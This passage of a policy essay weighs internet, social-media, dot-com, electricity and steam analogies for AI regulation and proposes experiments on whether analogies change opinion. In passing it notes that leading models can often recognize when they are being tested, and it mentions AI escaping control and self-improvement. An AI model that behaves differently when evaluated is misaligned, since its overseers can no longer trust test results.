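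Bloomberg's Parmy Olson recommended the internet as the best single parallel for AI in an April 2024 column that also ran in the Taipei Times. She preferred it to the steam engine partly because people still feel the web's good and bad effects, while the harm steam power did to workers is a distant memory. That is a fair reason to choose the internet, but it doesn't settle which lesson to draw from the internet's history.

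### Section 230 and the framework of 1997

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act grew out of a dispute about moderation. In 1991 a court cleared CompuServe, an online service, of liability for material it hadn't reviewed. In 1995 a New York court ruled that another service, Prodigy, could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it screened what users wrote and was therefore acting as a publisher. Moderating posts thus increased a service's legal risk.

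Congress removed that risk in February 1996. Under 47 USCS § 230, no online service may be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. If a customer libels a cook on a restaurant review site, the cook can sue the customer but not the site. A second clause protects services that take down objectionable material in good faith. The law was partly an attempt to protect children, though many people now blame it for the dangers they face online. Its stated aims, in the official text on govinfo, include removing disincentives to develop filters that help parents restrict what their children see.

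Brannon and Holmes's *Section 230*, an overview for the Congressional Research Service, explains that courts have used the law to block many kinds of lawsuits and to override state laws that would make services liable for other people's content. Services remain responsible for content they develop themselves. The Supreme Court struck down the act's ban on indecent material in Reno v. ACLU in 1997, but Section 230 survived.

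The Clinton White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* in July 1997. It set out five principles:

1. The private sector should lead.
2. Governments should avoid undue restrictions on electronic commerce.
3. Where rules are necessary, they should be predictable, minimal, consistent and simple.
4. Governments should recognize what is unusual about the internet, and not assume that rules for telephones or television fit it.
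5. The same legal principles should apply across state and national borders.

The framework did not bind any business. In an accompanying directive (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997), President Clinton told the heads of federal agencies to follow its principles in anything they did about electronic commerce. Abroad, American negotiators were to seek a tariff-free internet. In its summary, the White House said it wanted to preserve the internet as a "non-regulatory medium". In a joint statement in November 1998 (govinfo), the United States and Australia recommended a "light touch" where regulation was necessary.

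The policy was less hands-off than its reputation suggests. The administration wanted stronger copyright treaties, action against online fraud and a way for law enforcement to recover encryption keys. It preferred to let companies regulate themselves on privacy, but said that it would reconsider if they failed and that children might need government action sooner. Congress passed a children's privacy law in 1998, but not the broader privacy law that the Federal Trade Commission asked for in 2000.

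Senator Ted Cruz of Texas and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, have cited the Clinton policy as a model for AI. Anyone who wants to copy it should also say who will check whether self-regulation is working and when they will do so.

### How much of the growth came from the rules

The web was already growing quickly before Section 230 became law in February 1996. Matthew Gray, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, counted 130 websites in June 1993 and estimated that there were about 100,000 in January 1996, which means the number had doubled about every three months. Over the following year it rose to roughly 650,000, doubling every four to five months. Section 230 therefore cannot have started the boom. The slower growth afterward doesn't show that the law was useless, because growth usually slows as the base gets larger.

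The internet began with public research money. The Defense Department paid for its forerunner, the ARPANET, from the late 1960s, and the National Science Foundation ran the main American network for civilian research until 1995. The web came from CERN, a publicly funded physics laboratory near Geneva, and the first widely popular browser, Mosaic, came from a federally funded center at the University of Illinois. The Clinton White House said, correctly, that government had helped to finance the internet's early development and that the private sector deserved most of the credit for its later expansion.

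The light rules for websites also depended on strict rules for telephone companies. Federal regulators had forced the telephone company to let customers connect their own equipment, which later included modems. From 1983 they also exempted online services from the per-minute fees that long-distance carriers paid to reach local networks. Most American households could therefore stay online for hours for the price of one local call, while many Europeans paid by the minute. The 1997 framework called for fair prices for connecting to monopoly phone networks, open access and an independent regulator to enforce competition. A government that copied the whole policy for AI might start with rules on access to chips and cloud computing, which a few companies control.

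Ordinary commercial law also helped online shopping grow. Every state had adopted the Uniform Commercial Code, a common set of rules for sales and other transactions. Federal law limited a cardholder's loss from credit card fraud to $50, which made it less frightening to type a card number into a website. A 1992 Supreme Court decision about mail-order companies spared most out-of-state sellers, including online shops, from collecting sales tax. The economist Austan Goolsbee estimated in 2000 that enforcing existing sales taxes online could reduce the number of online buyers by as much as 24 percent.

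Evidence also suggests that light rules helped. The legal scholar Anupam Chander argued in 2014 that American liability, copyright and privacy law explains much of why the big internet companies grew up in Silicon Valley rather than in Europe or Asia. A site that risked a lawsuit over every video a stranger uploaded would have had trouble finding investors. Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker found in 2011 that after European countries introduced privacy rules, banner ads there lost about 65 percent of their effect on people's stated intention to buy. But since 2000, European law has also protected sites that host other people's material, provided they remove anything illegal once they know about it, and Europe still produced few giants. American companies also had more venture capital and one large market with one main language.

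No one has credibly estimated what percentage of the growth each cause explains, and such percentages may not exist. If social networks needed both cheap connections and protection from lawsuits, removing either would have eliminated all their growth, so each would account for 100 percent of it. At most, the evidence supports the conclusion that light rules probably helped services built on users' posts a great deal and the early web as a whole only a little.

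### Regret over social media

American lawmakers applied the second lesson to AI as soon as they began holding hearings on ChatGPT. *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the transcript of the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing on May 16, 2023, contains several versions of it. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, said that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media" and now had to act on AI before the risks became real. Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, recalled that the government had absolved online platforms from liability to give a new industry breathing space, and said he didn't want to repeat that mistake. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, described a mother who reports three times that an app is being used to bully her child, gets no answer, and cannot sue after the child's suicide. He asked the witnesses whether they agreed that this should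 not happen again.

Blumenthal regretted that Congress had failed to write rules, whereas Durbin and Graham regretted a rule it had written. The first regret leads to new duties for AI companies, while the second leads to making sure people can sue them. Maas points out in *AI is Like…* that a vague term can hold together a coalition whose members want different things, and "the mistakes of social media" seems to be such a term. At the same hearing, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, drew a separate lesson from the internet. She cited Napster, the file-sharing service that cost musicians a lot of money, to argue that AI companies should get artists' consent and pay them.

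Reporters repeated the comparison. Courthouse News opened its story on the hearing by describing a chance to learn from what some members saw as a failure to regulate social media. The phrase "what they see as" let the reporter convey the lesson without endorsing it.

Blumenthal repeated the lesson at two more hearings that year. In July he warned against the earlier decision "to delay and disregard the danger" (Senator Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*). In September he added that AI would be harder to contain than social media once it was released (Senator Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*).

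By 2026 the lesson had become mostly about children. Axios' *Sen. Hawley says AI profits don't justify "destroying children's lives"* (2026) reports an interview with Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, on the day in March that a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a social media case. Hawley used the interview to press for the GUARD Act, his bill with Blumenthal on chatbots and minors. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30, according to Senator Hawley's office's *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). Senator Blumenthal's office's *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved* lists what it would do:

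- ban AI companions for minors;
- require chatbots to disclose that they are not human;
- create crimes for companies that knowingly or recklessly offer minors chatbots that engage in sexual conduct or encourage suicide.

Blumenthal told the committee that social media had taught him not to trust technology companies to regulate themselves. IAPP's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate* reports that regret over social media was motivating lawmakers to move faster on chatbots. It quotes Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, saying that Congress has "even less time" with AI.

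Regret did not quickly lead to a law. News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported in September that Congress could plausibly pass only a fairly weak measure on AI's electricity costs before the November elections. The Democrats, who won those elections, now argue that AI's rapid growth requires action, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026).

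The lesson also implies that earlier rules would have prevented the harm. The children's privacy law of 1998 is a useful test of this claim because it came years before Facebook. It restricts collecting data from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Many social networks responded by banning younger children in their terms of use, but millions of children got in by giving a false age. An early rule can therefore fail if nobody can check compliance. The GUARD Act's ban on AI companions for minors also depends on companies knowing who is a minor.

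Sam Altman of OpenAI objected to the comparison at the 2023 hearing, saying that "this is not social media". He described ChatGPT as a "single-player experience", in which one person gets help producing something and can check or change it before it spreads. This difference matters for election rumors, which do harm by spreading, but much less for a lonely teenager who confides in a chatbot and can be harmed without any audience. Altman also told Hawley that OpenAI had no advertising business and so no reason to keep people hooked, but the company began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026.

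### The crash and the debt

Between March 2000 and October 2002, the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index, lost 78 percent of its value. It took about fifteen years to recover. Telephone companies that had borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable went bankrupt, and accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom led Congress in 2002 to tighten the rules for auditors and company accounts. People still kept using the internet, and later companies used the surplus cable cheaply. The dot-com crash therefore doesn't support writers who infer from falling share prices that AI doesn't work.

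The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, describes repeated swings since July in how much investors expected AI companies to earn. It links some of the volatility in asset prices to doubts about how fast companies will build data centers and how much of the investment will turn into earnings. These swings are not a collapse, so the claim that AI is repeating the dot-com crash is still a forecast.

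Central banks worry more about how companies are paying for AI. On November 18 the European Central Bank (ECB) wrote that the rapid shift to borrowing invited "historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles", the second being the mortgage boom that led to the financial crisis of 2008. Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, sets out the details:

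- *Hidden commitments.* Big technology companies promise to rent data centers that other firms own, and the owners borrow against those promises. Under American accounting rules, a lease doesn't appear on the balance sheet until the building or equipment comes into use. The ECB put such off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion for eight companies. The US Federal Reserve, counting differently, found more than $3 trillion at seven.
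- *Circular revenue.* Chip makers often finance the customers who buy their chips. The sales look like evidence of demand, but part of that demand comes from the seller's own money.
- *Delayed recognition.* If earnings disappoint, the full debt would gradually appear in the companies' accounts and their credit ratings would suffer.

The parallels with 1999 and 2007 imply different dangers. Suppose a data center costs $100 million and turns out to be worth $60 million. If shareholders paid for all of it, they bear the whole $40 million loss. If they put in $20 million and borrowed $80 million, they lose their $20 million and the lenders lose another $20 million, a quarter of what they lent. Lenders with losses like that may cut off credit to firms that have nothing to do with AI. The dot-com crash mainly hurt shareholders, and the American recession that followed was mild. In 2008 the losses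 spread through banks and other lenders.

Journalists can change the danger that a historical analogy implies by shortening it. Euronews' headline, *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026), kept only one of the ECB's two analogies, while the headline on Lichtenberg's Fortune story kept both. Someone who reads only the Euronews headline will probably think of ruined investors rather than failing lenders.

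Other officials gave similar warnings without relying on either parallel. Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026) reports concern among the Federal Reserve's rate-setters as well. The Bank of England calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and concludes that trouble in one market has become more likely to spread to others. The Bank expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Randall's *Is the AI stock boom heading for a dot-com reckoning?* (2026) describes research finding that a correction could be severe whether or not today's prices are a bubble. If that is right, regulators can act without first settling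 whether 2026 resembles 1999.

### What each lesson adds and hides

| Lesson | What is regulated | At what moment | By whom | With what instrument | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules brought growth | Fraud and other misconduct by firms and users | After harm appears | Courts and existing agencies, under one national policy | General law, industry standards, protection from some lawsuits | Public investment; harms that later correction cannot undo |
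| Governments acted too late on social media | Consumer products, above all chatbots that children use | Before use becomes widespread | Legislatures, consumer agencies, courts | Age limits, disclosure, liability, criminal penalties | Industrial and military uses; benefits that early rules might delay |
| The dot-com crash | Borrowing, company accounts and lenders | During the boom | Central banks and financial regulators | Disclosure, stress tests, capital requirements | Harm to people from the systems themselves |

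The first lesson makes federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state rules, look natural. The moratorium on state AI laws proposed in 2025 would have done this. Section 230 is a precedent for preemption, but the 1997 framework is a weaker one because the Clinton administration wanted the states to adopt uniform commercial laws themselves. Preemption also doesn't have to mean light rules. The Senate draft of September 2026 would override state laws while letting the federal government block unsafe models.

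The internet analogy also makes protection from liability look natural, but a chatbot's answer, unlike a post on a website, has no other author whom an injured person could sue. Gary Marcus drew the same distinction, between reproducing and generating content, at the 2023 hearing. An AI company that asked for immunity for its own model's output would be asking for more than websites got in 1996. ChatGPT was already hugely popular when Altman told Graham that OpenAI was not claiming Section 230's protection, so AI's early growth evidently didn't depend on it.

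People who remember social media are likely to think of child safety and early rules, which the first lesson makes easy to postpone. They may think less about AI that companies use out of public view, for example to screen tenants. The dot-com crash brings in officials whom the other families of analogy rarely involve, and it raises the possibility that AI could hurt people who never use it, through their pensions or their bank. But the crash is a poor guide to product safety, because a financially sound AI company could still sell a dangerous product.

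None of the three lessons is much help with weapons or with AI systems that escape human control. The internet's best-known harms came from what people and companies did with it, and there was no risk of a website resisting being switched off. The Bank of England mentions recent incidents that show how hard AI agents are to control, but it treats them as a cyber and operational risk to the financial system and doesn't draw the point from the dot-com comparison. At the 2023 hearing, Hawley compared AI to the internet to convey its scale, and to the atomic bomb when he wondered how badly it might end. When Durbin asked about risks from abroad, Altman also used a nuclear comparison, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency.

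## Electricity: slow spread and rules on use

Comparing AI with electricity mostly brings benefits to mind, because hardly anyone remembers electricity's early fires and electrocutions, whereas many people who compare AI with the internet remember the harm the internet did. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, made the electricity comparison famous. insideHPC's *Andrew Ng on why Artificial Intelligence is the New Electricity* (2017) quotes him listing agriculture, transportation, communication and manufacturing among the industries that electricity transformed.

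Lynch (2017) reports on a talk at Stanford's business school in which Ng forecast that AI would transform practically every industry "in the next several years". Electricity took several decades to do so, so the forecast doesn't fit the history behind the slogan. Ng also warned that AI would compete with many people for their jobs, and suggested that the government pay the unemployed to study. People who repeat the slogan usually leave out both the warning and the suggestion.

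Some policy writers now use the comparison to argue against early laws. CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, holds that regulators "didn't rush" when steam and electricity arrived, but waited until they could see the dangers of particular applications. Others argue that AI will spread slowly, as electricity did, so governments should regulate how people use it rather than how companies develop it.

### Steam and the Industrial Revolution

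Business leaders often choose steam instead. The Taipei Times column that recommended the internet as an analogy was partly a complaint about this habit, and cited Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who called steam the closest metaphor for what AI means for humanity. Steam suggests an even slower spread than electricity, since more than 60 years passed between Thomas Newcomen's first commercial engine and James Watt's improvements. Its history also weakens the case for waiting to regulate. Exploding boilers killed hundreds of steamboat passengers before Congress passed a safety law in 1838, and the law worked badly until Congress strengthened the inspections in 1852.

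Comparing AI with the whole Industrial Revolution draws attention to workers. In Britain, wages lagged far behind output per worker until about 1840. In 1833, Parliament limited children's hours in textile mills and appointed inspectors. Makrehchi argues that concentrated ownership caused more of the era's tension than the factories did, and sees the same danger in a few companies' control of data and computing power. The electricity analogy rarely makes anyone think of unemployment, because electric motors mostly replaced steam engines rather than people.

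### Why factories took forty years

The economic historian Paul David wrote "The Dynamo and the Computer" in 1990 to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. He argued that electricity had once looked just as disappointing. In 1900, two decades after Edison patented his light bulb, only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. By 1929 the motors' share was about 78 percent, according to Devine (1983). David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, date the big acceleration in American manufacturing productivity to the years after the First World War.

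The delay was due in large part to how factories were built. As History News Network explains, a steam-powered factory ran its whole production line from one huge engine. Owners stacked the floors around it, and belts drove every machine at the same speed. When electricity arrived, many owners simply replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the belts, which saved little. Owners gained more when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then build on one floor, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

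This meant new buildings, training and ways of managing people, and few owners wanted to scrap a factory that still worked. Growing industries that needed new plants anyway changed first. Cheaper power from large central stations helped, as did a shortage of cheap labor after war and new laws cut immigration, so the motor alone doesn't explain the surge.

Economists expect any general purpose technology to follow roughly this pattern, in which companies spend years on complementary inventions and reorganization before productivity gains appear in the statistics. The theory is plausible but hard to refute early on, because a useless technology would also leave productivity flat.

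Some of the obstacles that slowed the spread of electricity do not apply to AI. Nobody has to rewire a building to use a chatbot, and the network that delivers it already exists. But offices still have to reorganize their work, as factories did. The comparison therefore gives reason to expect a delay, but not to expect that it will last forty years.

### Insurers, commissions and farm lines

Edison opened his first American central station in New York in September 1882. By then fire insurers had begun writing rules for electric lighting, because they had to pay when a badly insulated wire burned down a mill. In 1894, with insurers' support, the engineer William Henry Merrill opened a testing laboratory in Chicago that became Underwriters Laboratories. Three years later insurers, engineers and manufacturers produced the first National Electrical Code, a set of wiring rules. Cities and states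 wrote the code into law, and inspectors still check buildings against it.

States also regulated electricity prices, because electricity tended toward local monopoly. Two companies running wires down the same street would duplicate an enormous expense. Wisconsin and New York gave state commissions power over electricity rates in 1907, and most states followed within about a decade. A company typically got an area to itself and in return had to serve everyone there at approved prices, which covered its operating costs and a set return on its investment. A company with yearly operating costs of $60 million, $500 million invested and an allowed return of 8 percent could collect $60 million + 0.08 × $500 million = $100 million a year. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main electric company, had asked for state regulation as early as 1898, partly because it would protect companies like his from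 competitors.

The codes and commissions did not bring power to most farms. In the mid-1930s about nine in ten American city homes had electricity, but only about one in ten farms did. Private companies saw little profit in building long lines for few customers. From 1935 the federal Rural Electrification Administration made low-interest loans to farmer-owned cooperatives, and by the early 1950s the great majority of farms had power.

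CEPA is right that no American agency had to approve electricity before people could use it. But insurers set conditions from the start, and the British Parliament did rush to regulate it. The Electric Lighting Act of 1882 let local authorities buy out an electric company after 21 years, which discouraged investors so much that Parliament doubled the period in 1888. That act gives opponents of early AI laws a better argument than the claim that nobody rushed to regulate electricity.

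| Policy question | "AI is the new electricity" | Electricity's full history |
|---|---|---|
| What is regulated? | Very little | Wiring, appliances, monopoly suppliers and dangerous uses |
| At what moment? | After harm appears, if at all | Before an inspector approves a building, then for as long as the company operates |
| By whom? | Markets and existing agencies | Insurers, standards bodies, city inspectors, state commissions and federal lenders |
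| With what instrument? | Investment, training and light-touch regulation | Product tests, codes, price controls, a duty to serve everyone and public loans |
| What does the analogy leave out? | Accidents, monopoly and people whom the market doesn't serve | Systems that pursue goals, misuse by attackers, and rivalry between states |

Price commissions suit AI models less well than electricity, because competition between electricity companies meant duplicate wires, whereas several companies sell competing AI models over the same internet. The case for utility-style rules is stronger where a few firms control part of the industry, such as cloud computing. *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, recommends that for each layer of AI's supply chain, policymakers consider tools used to regulate networks, platforms and utilities.

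The insurers' role is harder to copy. They paid for testing because they bore the losses and could see what caused them. In 2025, some American insurers sought permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Insurers have little reason to fund a laboratory to prevent losses they don't cover, so a legislator who wants an Underwriters Laboratories for AI may first have to settle who is liable.

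### AI as normal technology

The most developed argument from slow spread is in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" to mean that it is a tool people can keep under control, and that its effects will depend on institutions as much as on inventions. The word doesn't mean unimportant, since they count electricity as normal too.

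They separate four stages: researchers improve the methods, companies turn these into products, people start to use the products, and organizations and laws change to fit. Each stage has its own speed limit. For example, a tool sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly relying on what doctors already knew. Failures like this make careful institutions slow to adopt AI, however quickly the methods improve.

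Narayanan and Kapoor infer that most benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when companies develop it. They therefore favor sector-by-sector rules on use, along with *resilience*, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Their proposals include incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, early warning systems and stronger defenses for software and infrastructure. They would counter fake emails that steal passwords by improving email filters and browsers rather than by building a model that refuses to write them, because the model can't distinguish such a message from ordinary marketing.

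They oppose what they call nonproliferation, such as requiring licenses to build powerful models or banning models that anyone can download. They think these measures are hard to enforce, concentrate power in a few companies and leave society exposed if they fail. They still want governments to act, by helping AI spread through training, open data and a more reliable power grid.

Jotwell, which publishes reviews of legal scholarship, points out that the essay's argument doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes. The phrase "normal technology" in the essay's title is therefore not a reason for legislators to reject a deepfake bill.

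### Has AI spread slowly?

Whether AI has spread faster than electricity did depends on whether one counts users or hours of use. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. Electric light had reached 3 percent of homes after two decades. But most people used AI so little that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

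If people use AI for a share *h* of their working hours and it makes those hours more productive by a proportion *s*, overall labor productivity rises by about *h* × *s*. The study put the gain at 0.125 to 0.875 percent, which implies an *s* of 25 percent. The same economists later estimated that AI use had reached 5.7 percent of working hours in August 2025. At the same *s*, the gain would be about 1.4 percent, a fast rise from a low base but still far from a transformed economy.

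In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) reported in May that American economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5 percent. Employment and wages were still rising for radiologists, whose jobs had recently seemed vulnerable. These figures are evidence against forecasts of sudden mass unemployment, but they provide little evidence about whether AI will take ten years or forty to spread, because a gain of one or two percent over several years is easy to miss in national statistics. Electricity also had no measurable effect on productivity three and a half years after Edison's station opened. National averages can also hide harm to particular groups of workers. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young Americans' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen relative to other occupations, though economists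 dispute the cause.

Narayanan gave more direct evidence in a July 2026 keynote, which AI as Normal Technology published under the title *What will be left for us to work on?* His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70 percent accuracy might do 70 percent of tasks correctly every time, so a company could give it those tasks, or it might fail unpredictably on three in ten attempts at any task, so someone would have to check everything. Narayanan also said that the last stage, when organizations adapt to the technology, had barely begun even in software engineering. Unreliability is a good explanation for slow adoption so far, but developers may be able to fix it much faster than factory owners could replace their buildings.

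### Goals, speed and self-improvement

Unlike an electric motor, an AI agent can pursue a goal through many steps that nobody specified, some of which may be harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that organizations don't give a system important decisions until it has done well in less important ones. They argue that a robot that stole paperclips because someone asked for them quickly would never be given such decisions. This is reassuring if good behavior in small tasks predicts good behavior in large ones. It is less reassuring for models that can recognize when they are being tested, as the leading ones often can.

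Critics also doubt that careful institutions will determine how fast AI spreads. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the most aggressive adopters will, and cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions without waiting for their hospitals. A later guide in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, answers that having access to AI is different from changing how one works. It cites an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12 percent of doctors used chatbots for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent a year earlier. The two surveys evidently measured different things, so a reporter who quotes either should explain what counted as use.

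The hardest objection is that AI now helps build its successors, which electricity never did. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted in February that the leading American laboratories would automate more and more of their research during the year. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) expects a model to train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, at least as a small demonstration. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he knows the work well but also has a stake in it. If each model speeds up work on the next, past delays are a poor guide to future ones. The AI Futures Project adds that laboratories are lightly regulated and very good at using AI, so they face few of the barriers that slow hospitals.

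Narayanan and Kapoor's reply has shifted. In September 2025 they wrote that AI researchers were nowhere near such a loop. By July 2026 Narayanan was calling self-improvement achievable in the laboratory but denying that it would quickly transform the economy. A better model can't speed up a clinical trial that has to follow thousands of patients for years, or rewrite a hospital's rules. He now says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, possibly through self-improvement, and the guide concedes that he and Kapoor are more likely to be wrong if such a loop arrives. The underlying weakness, as *AI Is Not Normal Technology* points out, is that gradual effects so far don't show that AI belongs with earlier technologies.

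In May 2026 the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also by Kapoor and Narayanan, acknowledged that attackers can do harm with AI without waiting for organizations to adopt it, even if offices and hospitals take decades to change. Their case against restricting models therefore depends on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do, and on investment in resilience. They call governments' record on that investment underwhelming. A legislator who accepts their argument would need to fund better defenses at schools, hospitals and power companies now, however long AI takes to raise productivity.

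## Testing whether analogies change readers' policy views

The comparison with electricity may persuade a reader to oppose licenses for AI models, but people who already oppose licenses also have a reason to like the comparison. An ordinary poll can't show which happened. Lucy Barnes and Timothy Hicks faced this problem in a 2022 study of British opinion on government debt. Politicians who want spending cuts often argue that a government, like a household, can't live beyond its means. Barnes and Hicks chose this analogy because it seemed more likely than most to persuade people. Britons who accepted it tended to favor cuts, but the experiments produced no evidence that it changed anyone's view of the budget. Barnes and Hicks concluded that people mostly use it to justify a preference they already have.

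Researchers who want to know whether an analogy changes readers' minds have to choose at random who reads it. They also have to make sure nothing else differs between the groups, which is difficult.

### Same story, one added comparison

To test whether the medicines analogy raises support for pre-market approval of AI models, researchers could give each participant one of three versions of a news story about a company's next release. The versions would be identical except for one sentence.

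| Version | Sentence added to the story |
|---|---|
| Story alone | None |
| Plain argument | "No outside body has to approve the model before its release." |
| Analogy | "No outside body has to approve the model before its release, as one must for a new drug." |

If readers of the third version support requiring approval more than readers of the first, the drug comparison may not be the reason. Many readers probably don't know that nobody has to approve an AI model, and that fact alone might alarm them. The difference between the second and third versions shows what the comparison adds. Many experiments on analogies have only the first kind of control, so they show only that an analogy has more effect than saying nothing.

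Experiments should measure support for specific policies. Someone who has just read about Hiroshima and someone who has just read about drug trials might both want "more regulation" of AI, but one may mean a treaty and the other a regulator. Researchers can base survey items on the five policy questions, which separate who would act, when and with what instrument. They can also use a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge proposed policies whose features vary at random, to estimate how much each feature adds to support. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports one on designs for AI regulation in seven countries, covering AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Nobody seems to have shown respondents an analogy before such an experiment, but it would be a natural next step.

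Asking readers whether they find an analogy convincing doesn't show whether it changed their policy views. CISSM (2025), a research center at the University of Maryland, reported that Americans can accept an argument against AI rules and still favor the rules.

Researchers should also take two inexpensive precautions. They should screen out inattentive people before showing them the story, because the story can affect who drops out or fails an attention check afterwards. And they should ask some participants again a week or a month later, because an opinion that lasts only until the end of a questionnaire won't affect how people vote or what they write to lawmakers.

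### How many people it takes

The number of participants depends mostly on how small an effect the researchers want to be able to see. If a share *p* of people support the policy and the analogy changes that share by δ, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ².

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent test, which limits false alarms to one in 20 when there is no effect. The 0.84 comes from 80 percent power, which means the experiment will detect a real effect of size δ four times out of five. The term 2p(1 − p) reflects the random variation in the two groups and is largest when opinion is evenly divided. With support near 50 percent, the formula simplifies to n = 3.92 / δ².

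| True difference | People per group | People for all three versions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 392 | 1,176 |
| 7.4 points | 716 | 2,148 |
| 5 points | 1,568 | 4,704 |
| 3 points | 4,356 | 13,068 |

The second row uses the average effect that Blair and colleagues found for historical analogies in foreign policy. Three points is a more cautious guess for the effect of one clause in a news story, and it would still matter on a closely divided question.

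Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people, and so does testing whether an analogy works better on people who know little about AI than on people who know a lot. That test compares two effects, each measured on half the sample. If the effects differ by 7.4 points, researchers need about 2,860 people per group to detect the difference, compared with 716 to detect an overall effect of that size.

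Researchers can save money by asking the policy question before the story as well as after it. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.7, the experiment needs only 51 percent as many people (1 − 0.7² = 0.51). But people who have just given an answer may stick to it to seem consistent.

### Crime as a beast, refugees in boxcars

An analogy can influence people even when nobody states it. In 1981 the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked Stanford students how the United States should respond to an invented crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a smaller neighbor. In one version, refugees fled in boxcars and officials held a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. In another, refugees fled in small boats and the briefing was in Dean Rusk Hall, named after a secretary of state during the Vietnam War. These details were irrelevant to the decision, but the students whose version hinted at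 the Second World War recommended stronger intervention. They did not rate the crisis as more similar to that war than the other students did.

Gilovich's sample was small, and participants had no firm views about the country in the scenario because it was fictional. If the result holds for AI, a reporter who writes about the "fallout" from a model's release might remind readers of the atomic bomb without explicitly comparing AI to it.

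The best-known experiments on metaphor and policy are about crime. Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky (2011) had people read a short report on rising crime in an invented city. Everyone saw the same statistics, but the report described crime to some readers as a beast preying on the city and to others as a virus infecting it. About three quarters of the first group proposed tougher enforcement, compared with a little over half of the second. Hardly anyone mentioned the metaphor when asked what had influenced their answer.

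Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers could not reproduce this result. In four experiments published in 2014, they added a version of the report without a metaphor and tried removing other figurative phrases that might have reinforced the comparison of crime to a beast or a virus. In two of the experiments, they also measured people's preferences before the reading. The metaphor made no detectable difference. Reading about crime made people favor enforcement more, whichever version they read. The researchers could detect this shift only because they had added the version without a metaphor and measured preferences beforehand.

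Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion on crime had shifted since their first study, so researchers needed current evidence of how people viewed each policy on the list. They ran three preliminary surveys to collect it, then two new experiments, and again found that the metaphor affected people's answers. This is a fair defense, but it also means the effect depends on which answers the researchers offer. The original gap of nearly 20 points is probably much too high a forecast for other topics. A new experiment would be more informative than another round of replies if both teams agreed on the texts and answer options in advance.

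The dispute is relevant to AI because views of AI have probably changed faster than views of crime, and a policy that sounded extreme in 2023 may sound ordinary now. Anyone who reuses an old questionnaire should first check how people now understand its policy options.

Analogies between policies have produced equally mixed results. Blair and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Jason Barabas and coauthors in which analogies increased support for health care reform. They also cite an experiment in Chile in which comparing police brutality with repression under the dictator Augusto Pinochet raised support for police reform, but only among people already inclined to want it, such as those on the left. Before running their own experiments, Blair and colleagues judged that, on balance, the evidence pointed to weak effects or none.

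Barnes and Hicks may have found no effect because Britons had heard the household analogy for years and learned nothing from hearing it again. The same could happen in an experiment that compares AI to the bomb. If an analogy has already persuaded most of the people it can persuade, an experiment will find no effect, even though earlier coverage had one.

### Presidents, Munich and Iran

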